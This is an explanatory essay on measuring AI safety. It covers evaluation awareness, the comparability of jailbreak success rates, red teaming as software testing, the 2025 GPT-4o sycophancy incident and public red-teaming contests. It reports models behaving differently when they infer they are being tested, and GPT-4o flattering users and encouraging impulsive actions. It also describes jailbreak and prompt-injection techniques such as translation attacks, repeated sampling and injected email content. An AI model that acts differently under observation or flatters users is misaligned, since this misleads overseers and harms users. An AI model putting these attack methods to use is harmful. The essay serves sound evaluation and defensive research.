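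Evaluators therefore can't correct a test score by a fixed amount, because the size and direction of the error depend on the model and on what it infers the test is about. Developers could at least measure the effect for each model. Anthropic reported that in 43 per cent of its automated audits of Claude Mythos 5.2, the model internally treated the situation as a test and this affected a real choice, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the company gave little or no indication of whether those choices made the model look safer or more dangerous. Without that information, readers can't tell whether to adjust the result up or down.

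The other option is to make tests harder to recognise. *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment*, a paper OpenAI published in June 2026, describes taking real conversations with an earlier model, removing identifying details, and having the new model continue them. Models take these conversations for tests about as rarely as they do conversations in real use. The method also makes the test inputs more realistic, and a company with many millions of users can draw on far more conversations than anyone could write by hand. For failures that ordinary users run into, it could therefore raise the limit well above Kaur's 100,000 prompts. It helps less with new kinds of attack, because old conversations contain only what people had already tried.

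## Whether attack success rates can be compared

Readers use attack success rates to decide which of two systems is safer or which of two attacks is stronger. Chouldechova and colleagues at Microsoft argue that the rates often don't support such conclusions. Most of their examples are jailbreaks of older models, but the reasoning applies to any red-team exercise that reports its result as a percentage.

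Chouldechova and colleagues use a medical example to show why some attack success rates can't be compared. Suppose 65 per cent of patients survive for two years on a new treatment and 40 per cent survive for three years on the standard one. These figures don't show which treatment is better, because they measure different things, and adding more patients wouldn't help. Medical researchers are unlikely to make this mistake, but Chouldechova and colleagues found equivalent mistakes in well-known papers on jailbreaks.

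### What a success rate estimates

A measured success rate is an estimate of an underlying probability, and three things define that probability. The success criterion, s, gives the correct verdict on whether a response counts as a failure. The distribution of goals, D, covers the harmful requests that attackers might want answered. The conditions include the attacker's access, resources and number of tries, much like a threat model in ordinary security work. If the attacker makes one try at each goal, the probability is

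α = Pr[s(R; P) = 1], with P drawn from D,

where R is the system's response when the attacker pursues request P.

Testers can't observe α directly, so they estimate it using a finite list of requests in place of D and a judge, J, in place of s. Chouldechova and colleagues conclude that two success rates are comparable if the underlying probabilities are worth comparing and each rate is a valid measurement of its own probability. The first condition matters because a precisely defined probability can still be useless. For example, a tester could define failure as any response containing the word "hibiscus" and measure it perfectly without learning anything about safety.

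### One try and the best of many

In most jailbreak studies, the success rate is the share of requests for which an attack worked at least once. A researcher can therefore raise it just by making more attempts at each request.

Huang and colleagues reported that their jailbreak, Generation Exploitation, succeeded on 89 per cent of requests to Llama 2 13B Chat, compared with 31 per cent for an established method called GCG. For GCG, they ran 500 steps to improve a string of characters added to the request, then sampled one response. For their own method, they sampled eight responses at each of 49 model settings, and an automated scorer picked the most promising of the 392. If each response had only a 1 per cent chance of success, at least one of the 392 would still succeed 98 per cent of the time. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that a fairer comparison would also give GCG 392 chances,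 using the strings from its intermediate steps.

The number of tries matters in a way that a single-try average can't reveal. Suppose testers put the same harmful requests to two chatbots. Chatbot A has a 1 per cent chance of complying with any request on each try. Chatbot B has a 2 per cent chance with half the requests and never complies with the other half. If θ is the chance of success for a request and the K tries are independent, the best-of-K rate is

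1 − E[(1 − θ)^K],

where E is the average over requests.

| Tries per request | Chatbot A | Chatbot B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 9.1% |
| 100 | 63% | 43% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 50% |

The chatbots look identical at one try, but B is much safer against a persistent attacker. If A's developer published the single-try rate and B's developer published the best-of-100 rate, a buyer would see 1 per cent for A and 43 per cent for B, and would probably choose A.

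If tries are independent, a given average single-try success rate produces the highest best-of-many rate when every request is equally vulnerable, as with chatbot A. Real systems can fall well below that maximum. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, strong prompt injections worked on Opus 4.5 4.7 per cent of the time with one attempt, 33.6 per cent with ten and 63 per cent with 100. Equal, independent chances would have given about 38 per cent with ten attempts and 99 per cent with 100, so some targets were probably much harder to attack than others.

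Chouldechova and colleagues saw the effect of uneven chances when they repeated part of Huang and colleagues' experiment, sampling 49 responses to each of 100 harmful requests at every setting of the model. The single-try rate stayed at around 20 per cent except at the highest temperatures (temperature controls how randomly the model chooses words), but the best-of-49 rate rose with temperature. At higher temperatures, many requests became less likely to succeed on a single try, but fewer had almost no chance, so more requests succeeded at least once in 49 tries. The improvement that Huang and colleagues credited to particular settings came largely from combining random settings with many tries.

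This makes plain repetition an important baseline. Chouldechova and colleagues took 160 requests from a comparison of 17 jailbreaks and gave each one, unaltered, to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times at a high temperature. At least one response counted as a success for 83 per cent of the requests. With about 50 tries, the original study's best jailbreak had reached 88 per cent on that model, and most of the others were below 60 per cent. The two studies used different judges, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. But a researcher who reports a best-of-50 rate for a jailbreak should at least show that it beats repeating the unaltered request 50 times.

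The ranking of attacks can also change as the number of tries grows. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, tested two attacks on GPT-4.1-mini. One randomly altered letters and capitals in the request, and the other added text written by a trained model. The random changes did worse with one try, but overtook the trained model's attack within 15 tries and reached a 93 per cent success rate after 1,000, compared with 75 per cent for the trained model's attack.

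Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, found a sharper reversal on the small model Vicuna-7B. An attack that repeatedly rewrote the request succeeded on 64 per cent of requests when allowed up to 25 responses, while a fictional scenario allowed one response succeeded on 32 per cent. When both attacks were limited to five responses, the rewriting attack's success rate fell to 16 per cent and the scenario's rose to 66 per cent. The change also reduced the rewriting attack from five separate searches to one, so the number of responses doesn't explain the whole reversal.

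A success rate is also ambiguous when an attack has several versions. Suppose a jailbreak comes in ten templates, and each works on a different tenth of the requests. The best single template has a success rate of 10 per cent, but an attacker who can choose a template for each request succeeds every time. Chouldechova and colleagues found that one paper calls the first rate "Top-1" and another uses that name for the second. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) argues that researchers should report how success varies across versions, because a developer who fixes only the version with the headline rate may leave the model vulnerable to other requests.

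### Different requests and different attackers

A list of requests can misrepresent the goals it is meant to stand for. The 160 requests in the comparison of 17 jailbreaks were meant to violate AI companies' usage policies. Without any jailbreak, the models complied with between 31 and 52 per cent of them, and with over 80 per cent in some categories. But a chatbot can safely answer some of these requests, such as "What are some tips for successfully using adult dating apps?" Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten requests about political activities against OpenAI's policy and judged that compliance would clearly violate it in one case, arguably in seven and clearly not in two. The original study had cited a success rate of over 80 per cent in this category as evidence that attacks could defeat OpenAI's ban.

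Comparing success rates between categories of harm is just as risky. If the requests about adult content are mild and the requests about hate speech are extreme, a model will comply with more of the adult content requests even if its safeguards are equally good in both areas. The comparison makes sense if both sets of requests reflect what users really ask for, because it then shows which failure happens more often in practice.

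Even when two systems are given the same requests and scored by the same judge, their attack success rates aren't comparable if the attacks were designed for only one of them. OpenAI (2025) published results from an exercise in which it and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's models. For one test, OpenAI took conversations that human red teamers had developed against particular OpenAI models and replayed them unchanged on Claude. The Claude models did very well, but OpenAI warned that this was not a like-for-like comparison, because Claude might have weaknesses that nobody had looked for.

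### Judges that make different mistakes

Judges make two sorts of mistake, and both affect the success rate. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real failures that the judge catches, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of acceptable responses that it wrongly flags. With one try per request, the expected success rate is

TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α).

In Chouldechova and colleagues' example, two systems both have a true failure rate of 50 per cent, and the judge is right about 80 per cent of the responses from each. For the first system, the judge catches 76 per cent of failures and wrongly flags 16 per cent of acceptable responses, so the expected measured attack success rate is 46 per cent. For the second, it catches 90 per cent and wrongly flags 30 per cent, which gives 60 per cent. The second system looks less safe only because the judge makes different mistakes about it.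 This can happen even when the same judge scores both systems with equal overall accuracy.

Changing the judge can reverse a comparison. In one study that Chouldechova and colleagues cite, a rule-based judge gave attack success rates of 24 per cent on Claude Haiku and 40 per cent on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With ChatGPT as the judge, the rates were 64 and 36 per cent. Judging also affected the exercise between OpenAI and Anthropic, where Claude matched OpenAI's o3 model in one jailbreak scenario only after OpenAI allowed for errors by the automated judge. Technology Magazine's *What Can We Learn from OpenAI & Anthropic's AI Safety Test?* explains that the judge may have unfairly penalised Claude for refusing in a more nuanced way than OpenAI's models.

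An attack's measured success rate can depend heavily on the judge. Nguyen and colleagues tried eight attacks on three small open models, using 50 requests from AdvBench. One attack translated the requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic, then translated the answers back into English. It had the highest success rate of the eight, 96 per cent, under a judge that only checked for refusal phrases. It had the lowest, 2.7 per cent, when a language model assessed whether the answers were specific and convincing. When the researchers read 50 of the responses from Vicuna, they found that 31 had only translated the request.

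Judges used in published research can also err in opposite directions, by counting failed attacks as successes or by missing real successes. *JailMeter* (2026) compared eight judging methods on the same data. One caught 98.6 per cent of the real successes, but only 29 per cent of the responses it flagged were real successes. Another caught only 25.7 per cent of the real successes.

False positives inflate the success rate more when an attack is tried many times. Suppose a system never gives a harmful answer, but the judge wrongly flags 1 per cent of its responses at random. The best-of-100 rate will be 63 per cent, the same as chatbot A's. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports a similar effect for an attack that makes up to 10,000 attempts per request. In one comparison on a small model, this attack had the highest success rate of those tested, but the lowest after the researchers adjusted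 for the share of flagged responses that people considered harmful.

The same paper checked four automated judges against people's verdicts on 6,642 responses and found that the judges were often little better than chance. The title somewhat exaggerates the problem, because people labelled only responses that another automated judge had already flagged, which left out most of the obvious refusals that any judge would get right. But the judges' accuracy varied with the attack and the model, which undermines comparisons. Combining several judges didn't solve the problem, because they sometimes agreed on the wrong answer.

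If people label a sample of responses from each system, a tester can estimate the judge's error rates and rearrange the formula:

α = (measured rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

In the example with two systems, this gives (0.46 − 0.16) / 0.60 = 0.5 for the first and (0.60 − 0.30) / 0.60 = 0.5 for the second. The correction is only as accurate as the labels, and a best-of-many rate needs a more complicated correction.

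### Finding failures and measuring them

A red team is as disciplined as a benchmark if it fixes its goals, number of tries and success criterion in advance, and then checks its judge. It can still adapt its attacks during the test, as long as it keeps counting the same thing.

Keeping attack success rates comparable limits how far a red teamer can follow a lead. Suppose a red teamer notices on the fourth attempt that the email assistant obeys instructions in calendar invitations, and spends the next 50 attempts exploring that weakness. The success rate rises sharply, though the assistant hasn't changed. Following the lead was sensible if the aim was to learn how much damage an attacker could do, but the percentage now mostly reflects which attacks the tester chose to try.

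The discovery is still valid because a reproducible failure doesn't need a success rate to support it. The judge is also less of a problem, because a person can read the assistant's summary and check. Chouldechova and colleagues say their criticism doesn't apply to this kind of red teaming, which they describe as a type of "existence proof".

### Buyers and regulators who want numbers

Every model fails sometimes, so a list of examples doesn't help a buyer choose between models. Buyers need to know which model fails less often, and a regulator who wants to set a limit needs something to measure. VentureBeat, writing for corporate security staff, treats differences in attack success rates as a factor in purchasing and advises buyers to ask for rates at 50 and 200 attempts. Its own table lists 4.7 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 beside 89 per cent for GPT-5, a figure from another firm's test,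 though the article later acknowledges a "comparability problem". Developers also make comparison harder by reporting results differently. By mid-2026, according to a later VentureBeat comparison, Anthropic was publishing prompt-injection rates for several numbers of attempts and OpenAI a single score, while Google had published no such test for Gemini 3.

Anthropic called for standardised red teaming in June 2024 (Fortune, 2024). Standard procedures would remove differences in the number of tries, but Chouldechova and colleagues argue that they are neither sufficient nor always necessary for comparing attack success rates. A standard judge can still make different mistakes about different models. A test for toxic language in Canada needs different prompts in English and French, but the results are comparable if both versions measure the same concept properly.

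They respond to the objection by recommending more careful measurement. Testers should define what they are measuring, choose quantities whose comparison would support their claim, check that complying with each request would be a failure, and report the judge's errors separately for each system and attack. For example, two companies selling email assistants could agree to test against a scammer who may send each customer 20 emails, draw the scams from real complaints, and count an attack as successful only if the summary contains a working link. People would then check 200 summaries from each product to find the judge's errors.

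Nguyen and colleagues would add a curve showing how success grows with the number of tries, and the same curve for unaltered requests. Such curves needn't require very many tries. Feng and colleagues estimated how the chance of success varied across requests from 100 tries at each, and used this to predict the rate after 1,000. Their predictions were wrong by 1.7 percentage points on average, compared with 12 points for a simpler method that treated each request's observed success rate as its true rate. Feng and colleagues' method assumes that tries are independent, so it doesn't cover an attacker who learns from each response.

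Government testers already follow some of this advice. In 2025, NIST reported that DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94 per cent of malicious requests under a common jailbreak, compared with 8 per cent for American models. Judge error is unlikely to explain so large a gap, but some of it could be because certain developers had trained their models against that one jailbreak. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from NIST's AI testing centre, CAISI, largely avoids this problem when testing malicious cyber requests. CAISI put the same 30 requests to every model and used whichever of 30 public jailbreaks worked best on each. It also measured how much relevant detail the answers contained, because a model can comply without saying anything useful. The best jailbreak tended to make GLM-5.2's answers less detailed.

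Some harms remain hard to score even with good procedures. For instance, people disagree about what counts as stereotyping, so judges have no agreed criterion to apply. A regulator can still publish a definition and compare how often systems produce outputs that meet it, but someone who rejects the definition has no reason to accept the resulting ranking.

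## Red teaming, unit tests and quality assurance

A unit test avoids most of the problems with attack success rates because the programmer writes down the correct result before running the test. In *The Art of Software Testing*, a textbook first published in 1979, Myers (2012) requires every test case to describe the input and specify the correct output precisely. A tester who hasn't defined the correct output in advance tends to accept any plausible result.

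The email assistant's link filter suits this kind of test because it is ordinary code that always treats the same input the same way. If its test passed yesterday and fails today, somebody has changed the code or the list of malicious addresses.

Programmers need to be strict about components because small chances of error compound. In *Notes on Structured Programming*, Dijkstra (1970) observed that if each of N components is correct with probability p, the whole program is correct with a probability of about p^N. A program with 100 components, each 99 per cent likely to be correct, has only about a 37 per cent chance of being correct.

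### What changes with a language model

A language model normally chooses its words partly at random, so the same email can produce a different summary each time. A test that accepts only one exact text will reject good summaries, so the tester has to check for a property instead, such as whether the malicious link appears. If the assistant includes the link in 1 summary out of 20, a single run will pass 95 per cent of the time, so testers repeat the same input. When Bullwinkel and colleagues checked whether an image generator followed gender stereotypes in pictures of secretaries and bosses, they sent each prompt 50 times and labelled the people in the images by hand.

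Running a test repeatedly makes it harder to define a pass. Suppose the assistant mentions a certain deadline 98 per cent of the time, and the company considers that good enough. A test that requires 50 mentions in 50 runs will fail nearly two times in three, even though the assistant meets the company's standard. The developer could lower the threshold to 47 mentions, but the test would then be a statistical estimate from a small sample, much like a benchmark score. Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari (2026), in *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security*, warn that attack success rates have the same problem, because each rate comes from one session and an auditor may not be able to reproduce it. They suggest using a series of runs to get a rough benchmark value.

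Software without AI can also behave variably. The *Software Testing* chapter of SWEBOK, a reference guide to software engineering, cautions that the input alone doesn't always define a test, because a complex system may react differently to the same input.

The huge number of possible inputs is an old problem too. Dijkstra's university had a computer with a circuit for multiplying two 27-bit whole numbers. Each multiplication took only tens of microseconds, but trying all 2^54 of them would have taken more than 10,000 years. Testers could try only a negligible share and might miss whole classes of critical cases. Dijkstra concluded from this that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence. *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* explains that this is a slight exaggeration, because a programmer can try every input to a function that accepts only a few.

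Dijkstra's remedy was to use the mechanism's internal structure to show that it is correct, instead of treating it as a black box. A programmer can do this for the link filter by reading the code, seeing that it treats all unlisted links alike, and testing one unlisted link in place of them all. Nobody can yet read a large language model this way. Bullwinkel and colleagues say that ordinary security flaws are usually reproducible and explainable, but that when a prompt produces harmful content, they have little insight into why it did so or which other prompts might do the same.

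### The test-oracle problem

A tester also needs some way of telling right behaviour from wrong, which software engineers call a test oracle. A red team's judge is one example. The difficulty of finding an oracle is called the test-oracle problem. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, traces the term "test oracle" to a 1978 paper by William Howden. It reports that testers in industry mostly have no formal specification and must check a system's behaviour by hand. Research had offered them little help, as only 56 of the 694 publications that Barr and colleagues collected dealt with systems for which no automatic oracle exists.

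Testers rely on partial oracles. Cem Kaner gives several examples in *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing*. A person who doesn't know the product of 1.465732 and 2.74312 can still reject an answer of 7,000,000. An American postal code must have five or nine digits, so a program that produces one with six has a bug. A tester can also plant the correct answer in the test data. All of these checks can mislead. For example, a program that takes ten hours to add 2 and 2 still passes a test that only checks whether the answer is 4.

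Metamorphic testing uses another kind of partial oracle, a comparison of two outputs. The tester doesn't know the correct output for either input but knows how the outputs should be related. For example, rewording an email without changing its meaning shouldn't change the deadlines in the summary.

The table applies these ideas to the email assistant.

| Property | How a tester can judge it | Is a unit test enough? |
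|---|---|---|
| The filter removes a listed link and leaves the others | Compare the result with the expected text | Yes |
| The summary has at most 100 words | Count them | For one summary, yes, but the model needs many runs |
| The summary mentions a deadline that the tester put in the email | Look for the date | Partly, because the model can word the date in many ways and other emails may give other results |
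| Rewording the email leaves the deadlines unchanged | Compare the two summaries | Partly, for the same reasons |
| The summary of an angry complaint is fair | Have a person read both | No |
| No email can make the assistant insert a malicious link | Nobody can try every email | No, though one such email disproves it |

Developers can sometimes make a property easier to test by changing the design. If ordinary code deletes every link from every summary, customers will never see a clickable link, whatever the model writes. A programmer can read that code and unit-test it. Customers would lose some useful links, though, and a scammer could still try to get a false telephone number into the summary.

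### Testers who look for trouble

So far, this comparison has understated what software testing involves. Many testers would say they have for decades been doing what red teams do, and their textbooks support that claim.

O'Reilly's *The Psychology of Testing*, an extract from the second edition of Myers's book, defines testing as "the process of executing a program with the intent of finding errors". It rejects as "upside-down" the idea that testing should show that a program works. People tend to find what they are looking for, so testers should assume that the program contains errors and try to expose as many as possible. By this standard, a test succeeds when the program fails, and red teams measure success the same way.

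Other advice from Myers would also suit a red team. Testers should try invalid and unexpected inputs as well as valid ones. They should also look for things a program does that it shouldn't. For example, a payroll program might pay every employee correctly but also issue cheques to people who don't exist. Myers thinks testing a large program probably takes more creativity than designing it.

Software testers have also long adapted their tests to what they find. According to *History of Definitions of ET* (Bach, 2015), Cem Kaner used the term "exploratory testing" in 1988. By 2001, James Bach, another leading advocate, was defining it as testing in which the tester controls the design of the tests while performing them and "uses information gained while testing to design new and better tests". A red teamer who reads one summary before writing the next scam email does this. In 2015 Bach dropped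 the term because he considered all testing exploratory to some degree. The handbook *How to Break Software* similarly encourages testers to go off-script and follow their "nose for where the bugs are hiding".

Software testers disagree about how much of this work to write down. Kaner's version of the 2001 definition added that exploratory testers needn't leave materials that let others repeat their tests. Myers advises against inventing tests at the keyboard and then throwing them away, because the company loses its investment. Red teams face the same choice, and many turn their findings into regression tests.

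Testers can also search automatically for failures that nobody predicted. *An Empirical Study of the Reliability of UNIX Utilities* (Miller, Fredriksen and So, 1989) describes how noise on a telephone line during a storm added stray characters to one researcher's commands and crashed some basic programs. The researchers then wrote a program called fuzz, which generates random characters, and fed its output to 88 standard programs for the UNIX operating system. On the six versions of UNIX that they tested widely, between 24 and 33 per cent of the programs crashed or got stuck. Some of those versions had already been through commercial product testing. One of the bugs came from the same programming practice that had given the Internet worm, a program that spread itself between computers, one of its ways in.

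Fuzzing, as testers now call this technique, largely avoids the oracle problem. Miller and colleagues counted a program as faulty only if it crashed or hung, and didn't check whether its output was correct. Almost any specification would treat a crash as a failure. But a language model that receives nonsense will usually write something fluent, so not crashing is very little evidence that it is safe. Fuzzing could find faults in the software that fetches the user's messages, but it wouldn't detect that a summary had left out a bank's warning.

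Automated red teaming can be seen as fuzzing with a better-informed generator, where a judge rather than a crash identifies failures. Srivastava and colleagues describe ASTRAL, a tool that writes test prompts automatically and uses a language model to assess the answers. It found substantially more unsafe behaviour than fixed collections of prompts did. The judge makes this possible, but it also makes errors that crash detection mostly avoids.

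### Faulty requirements and deliberate opponents

One argument for separating QA from red teaming is that QA checks whether a product meets its requirements, whereas a red team may challenge the requirements themselves. Suppose an email assistant's summaries must mention every deadline, and a scammer tells a customer that their account will close unless they pay a fee by five o'clock. The assistant meets the requirement by including the false deadline, and its neutral wording may make the threat more convincing. A QA tester who counts missed deadlines would pass the summary, while a red teamer would report that the requirement helps scammers.

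But good software testers can make the same criticism. O'Reilly's *Higher-Order Testing*, a chapter preview from Myers's book, says an error occurs when a program doesn't do what its end user "reasonably expects it to do". It attributes most errors to misunderstandings as people turn users' needs into requirements and then into a program. Customers don't expect their assistant to help a scammer, so the false deadline is an error by this definition, even though the summary meets the written requirement.

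The definition works less well when the user is the one causing harm. Someone who gets a chatbot to write a fraudulent letter has got what they wanted, and the victim is somebody else. One could argue that this person's expectation isn't reasonable, but the definition then depends on a judgement about what users ought to be able to do. Software testers can also use other standards, such as those in a list by James Bach and Michael Bolton that Kaner reproduces. It includes consistency with regulations and with the image a product's maker wants to project, as well as with users' expectations. A tester who used the whole list could report the fraudulent letter as a bug. So red teams may attack the requirements more often than other testers do, but other testers can do it too.

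The defender also argues that a red team assumes somebody wants the system to fail. Dijkstra explained that a multiplier will perform only a tiny fraction of all possible multiplications in its lifetime, but people want every one to be right because they don't know which they will need. An engineer with a slightly faulty multiplier may never happen to need the numbers it gets wrong, but a scammer who finds an email that fools the assistant will send it again on purpose. Assuming an opponent also gives testers a reason to investigate behaviour that looks harmless. Myers's tester might treat the extra payroll cheques as a programming mistake, whereas a red teamer would ask whether a dishonest clerk could cause them and collect the money.

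This difference is real but doesn't cover everything red teams do, since Microsoft's red team also plays ordinary users. In one operation, Bullwinkel and colleagues held long conversations with a chatbot while playing people in distress, including someone who had lost a loved one and someone who spoke of self-harm. The team thinks harmful content is probably worse when a user comes across it by accident than when an attacker forces the model to produce it. These exercises have no opponent, and an experienced software tester would probably call them exploratory testing.

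The objection therefore shows that red teaming falls within software testing, and ISO reasonably treats it as a part of testing. Looking for unknown faults, adapting to the results and questioning the requirements are established practices in ordinary testing. Imitating an opponent is more distinctive, but it characterizes one kind of testing and is only part of what red teams do.

The objection doesn't justify using routine QA in place of red teaming. Myers describes how people ought to test, and complains that most programmers start from a false definition. A company whose testers only compare a product with its written requirements gets little benefit from the textbook's advice. Unit tests also have a limitation that doesn't depend on the tester's attitude. A programmer may search hard for a fault when writing a unit test, but on its thousandth run the test only checks that the same input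 still gives the same result.

### An outdated component

In one of Microsoft's cases, a red team found a flaw that routine maintenance could have fixed. Bullwinkel and colleagues examined a service that used generative AI to process videos and relied on an outdated version of FFmpeg, a widely used program for handling video files. An attacker could have uploaded a specially made file to make the service contact internal parts of the system that outsiders shouldn't reach, and might have gained greater privileges there. The developers updated FFmpeg and moved it into an isolated environment without network access.

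The flaw had little to do with AI. It was a well-known type, and a secure version of the component was available. An automatic check of the version number against a public list of vulnerabilities would probably have flagged it, for much less money than a red-team operation. The case is therefore poor evidence that red teams find different kinds of faults than routine checks do.

The FFmpeg case shows how an attacker's point of view can help a company decide what to repair. A version check can flag an outdated component, but a large product may generate many such warnings, most of them harmless in practice. The red team showed that strangers could reach this component and what they might gain from it. That gave the developers a reason to isolate the component as well as update it, and isolation may also protect the service against later flaws in FFmpeg.

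There was also no dispute that the red team had found a failure, because nobody wants strangers sending commands to internal systems. The other case, which involved ChatGPT, had no attacker, and the testers had much more trouble agreeing that anything was wrong.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model that most people then used in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. By Sunday 27 April, the company could see that something was wrong and changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. It began restoring the previous version the next day.

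OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains what each of the company's checks found before the release. The offline evaluations, which run a model on prepared data, covered subjects such as mathematics, coding, personality and general usefulness, and "generally looked good". None of the tests that OpenAI used for release decisions tracked sycophancy, although its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, explicitly discouraged it. OpenAI was researching related problems, such as emotional reliance, but hadn't yet made that research part of the release process.

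OpenAI then ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users while others kept the old one. The users who got it seemed to like it. OpenAI judges such tests by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, by which of two answers people prefer, and by how they use the product. But the update had also added a training signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI thinks probably made the model more agreeable. The test therefore relied partly on the kind of feedback that had probably helped cause the problem. Good ratings were weak evidence that the model was behaving well, because flattery tends to earn them.

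The expert testers came closest to catching the fault. They were experienced model designers who talked to each new version and judged how it felt to use, which OpenAI informally called "vibe checks". Some said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they didn't clearly identify sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI had to weigh these impressions against favourable results from the evaluations and the trial. It released the update and later called this the wrong decision.

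OpenAI's account doesn't mention any red teaming of this update. At the time, the company reserved red teaming for frontier models and products with risky new features. The expert testers had no script and no opponent to imitate, so their work was closer to exploratory testing. Imitating an attacker might not have helped much anyway. The safety tests that could block a release focused mostly on harm by malicious users, but sycophancy put ordinary users seeking advice or reassurance at risk.

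The case also doesn't fit the claim that QA checks requirements while red teams question them. OpenAI already had a written requirement against sycophancy but didn't test for it before release, which is a failure of QA. The company had tested many of the update's changes separately, and each had looked beneficial. In its early assessment, combining them may have caused the trouble, partly by weakening the main training signal that had kept sycophancy in check. Testing changes separately can't rule out a fault that appears only when they are combined. Georgetown Law's *AI Sycophancy & OpenAI* adds that Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer at the company, said the update had launched with a system message that had unintended effects on the model's behaviour.

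It is less certain that a suitable test would have prevented the release. *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now* argues that OpenAI should certainly have tested for sycophancy, but asks what the tests would have shown. There is no exact answer to how much encouragement a user should receive, so a tester would again need a partial oracle. The tester could show the model the same business plan twice, once as the user's own idea and once as a stranger's. If the model praises the plan much more highly when it is presented as the user's, the tester has evidence of flattery without deciding how good the plan is. A company could run this comparison on hundreds of plans before a release.

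The testers had no measurement of this sort to support their doubts, and OpenAI gave more weight to checks that had produced favourable numbers. It later promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release, even when those concerns rested on people's impressions and the trial results looked good.

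## Borderline cases

OpenAI's expert testers tried the GPT-4o update without a script or an opponent, so neither "red teaming" nor "benchmark" quite describes their work. Several established practices are just as hard to classify because each has only some of the features people associate with red teaming.

### Tools that automate attacks

Microsoft's red team built PyRIT, an open-source toolkit, because it had too many products to test by hand. Bullwinkel and colleagues list its main parts: collections of prompts, converters that put a prompt into another form, automated attack strategies, and scorers that grade the answers. Testers combine these parts as needed.

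PyRIT can be used for both benchmarking and red teaming. To run a benchmark, a tester could load the 300 benchmark emails, send each to the email assistant once, and have a scorer count the failures. To red team the assistant, a tester could set the goal of getting a malicious link into a summary and let an attack strategy revise its email after every reply. A company that reports only that it "tested with PyRIT" could have done either.

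Microsoft divides the work by purpose, not by tool or type of material. Its red team also curates sets of prompts and analyses the answers, while partner teams run the published safety benchmarks.

HarmBench (2024) is harder to place because it is a benchmark of automated red teaming. It tests various attack methods with the same harmful requests, on the same models, and by the same standard of success. Some methods revise their attacks in response to the model, and others send fixed text. The security company Gray Swan, which lists HarmBench among its own research, calls it a benchmark for "systematically evaluating harmful model outputs" in *Frontier Research That Has Defined the AI Security Field*.

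HarmBench as a whole is fairly described as a benchmark, but a method within it that keeps revising its attack on one model is also red teaming that model, in a narrow way. The method may find a new route to a listed harm, but it doesn't add harms to the list. HarmBench shows that testing can adapt to a system without discovering unknown harms, although the two often go together in human red teaming.

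### Fixed prompts under the name of red teaming

In September 2026, Scale AI tested six models with 1,849 prompts about cyber misuse. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) reported the results that November. People wrote the prompts, each a single message, to cover eight kinds of attacker capability and 20 tactics for getting a model to cooperate. A language model classified an answer as a violation if it was oriented toward attack and specific enough to act on.

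The worst performer, a model whose weights anyone can download, produced violations on 44 per cent of the prompts, or roughly 810. Every closed frontier model stayed below 16 per cent. The two best stayed below 1 per cent, or at most 18 violations each.

The prompts imitate attackers, so the test meets the adversarial criterion. However, all six models faced the same prompts, the harms came from a list, and the scoring rule was fixed, so the test is a safety benchmark with hostile questions. A benchmark was a sensible choice because Oathout and colleagues wanted to show that an attacker refused by one model can turn to a more permissive one. That requires comparing models, and six separate red teams would have given a much less reliable comparison.

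The name can mislead readers about what the low scores cover. Oathout and colleagues warn that attackers split a job into pieces that each look harmless, and they recommend scoring whole conversations. They also recommend testing the model as a coding agent that writes and runs software, with experts judging what it builds. A set of single messages can't test either of these, but a buyer who reads "red team" and "under 1 per cent" could easily assume that the figure covers both.

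Careful scoring rules don't show that a test is a benchmark, because red teams can use them too. In one method that suits both equally well, graders rate how harmful the request is before they see the answer, since a dangerous answer makes the same request look more malicious. They then rate how much closer the answer brought the user to causing harm. A working vulnerability scanner is a medium-level finding if the user asked to check their own code and a critical one if the user named a target.

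The choice of name seems to be largely habit. A month earlier, the same company had published a test of whether models give dangerous help with chemistry, and Sehwag (2026) called it a benchmark in *DualChem*. Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, introduced a safety index in *Toward a safer future* (2026). The index includes a test of whether refusals hold up under common adversarial techniques, and the firm calls this test an evaluation.

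### Attacks from public competitions

Gray Swan runs an online platform called the Arena, where people compete for prizes by getting AI models to break their rules. In *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, Kahn (2026) describes a prompt-injection contest with $300,000 in prizes from Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI. Gray Swan released new scenarios every week, and a person had to direct any AI agent that took part. This is red teaming because the competitors imitate an opponent and can change their approach when an attack fails.

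Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports results from a later contest, held from 16 to 27 November 2026. The 4,508 competitors sent 5.7 million messages and broke a model's rules 157,308 times, or in 2.8 per cent of attempts. The rate for individual models ranged from 0.3 per cent for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4 per cent for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Only 1,179 people, about a quarter, succeeded at least once, and they averaged 133 breaks each, so the rates probably depend a good deal on where this minority spent its time. Gray Swan hides the models' names, which at least stops competitors from choosing targets by reputation.

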